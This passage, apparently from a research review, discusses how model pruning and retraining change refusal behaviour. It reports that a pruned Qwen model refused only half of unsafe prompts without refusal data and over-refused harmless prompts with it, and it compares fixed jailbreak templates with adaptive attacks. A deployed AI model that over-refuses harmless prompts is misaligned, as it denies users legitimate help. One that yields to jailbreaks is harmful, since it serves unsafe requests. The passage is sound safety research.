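Retraining also plays a similar role in image classifiers and language models. Adversarial retraining affected image classifiers much more than the pruning rule did, and Dhoka and colleagues found that a language model's refusals after pruning depended heavily on the retraining data. Qwen refused only half of unsafe prompts after retraining on data with no examples of refusal. When the data included such examples, the model again refused many harmless prompts too, as it had before pruning.

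The rise and fall that Hasan and colleagues found resembles the one O'Brien Weiss and colleagues saw in image classifiers under transferred attacks but not direct ones. Like the transferred attacks, Hasan and colleagues' jailbreak templates were fixed in advance. Their automated attack did adapt to each model, and its results showed no steady trend with sparsity. A larger test with adaptive attacks could show whether light pruning makes refusal more robust or only changes which prompts get past it. It should also include newer models that reason at length before answering, since *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effects of compression on their safety as largely unexplored.
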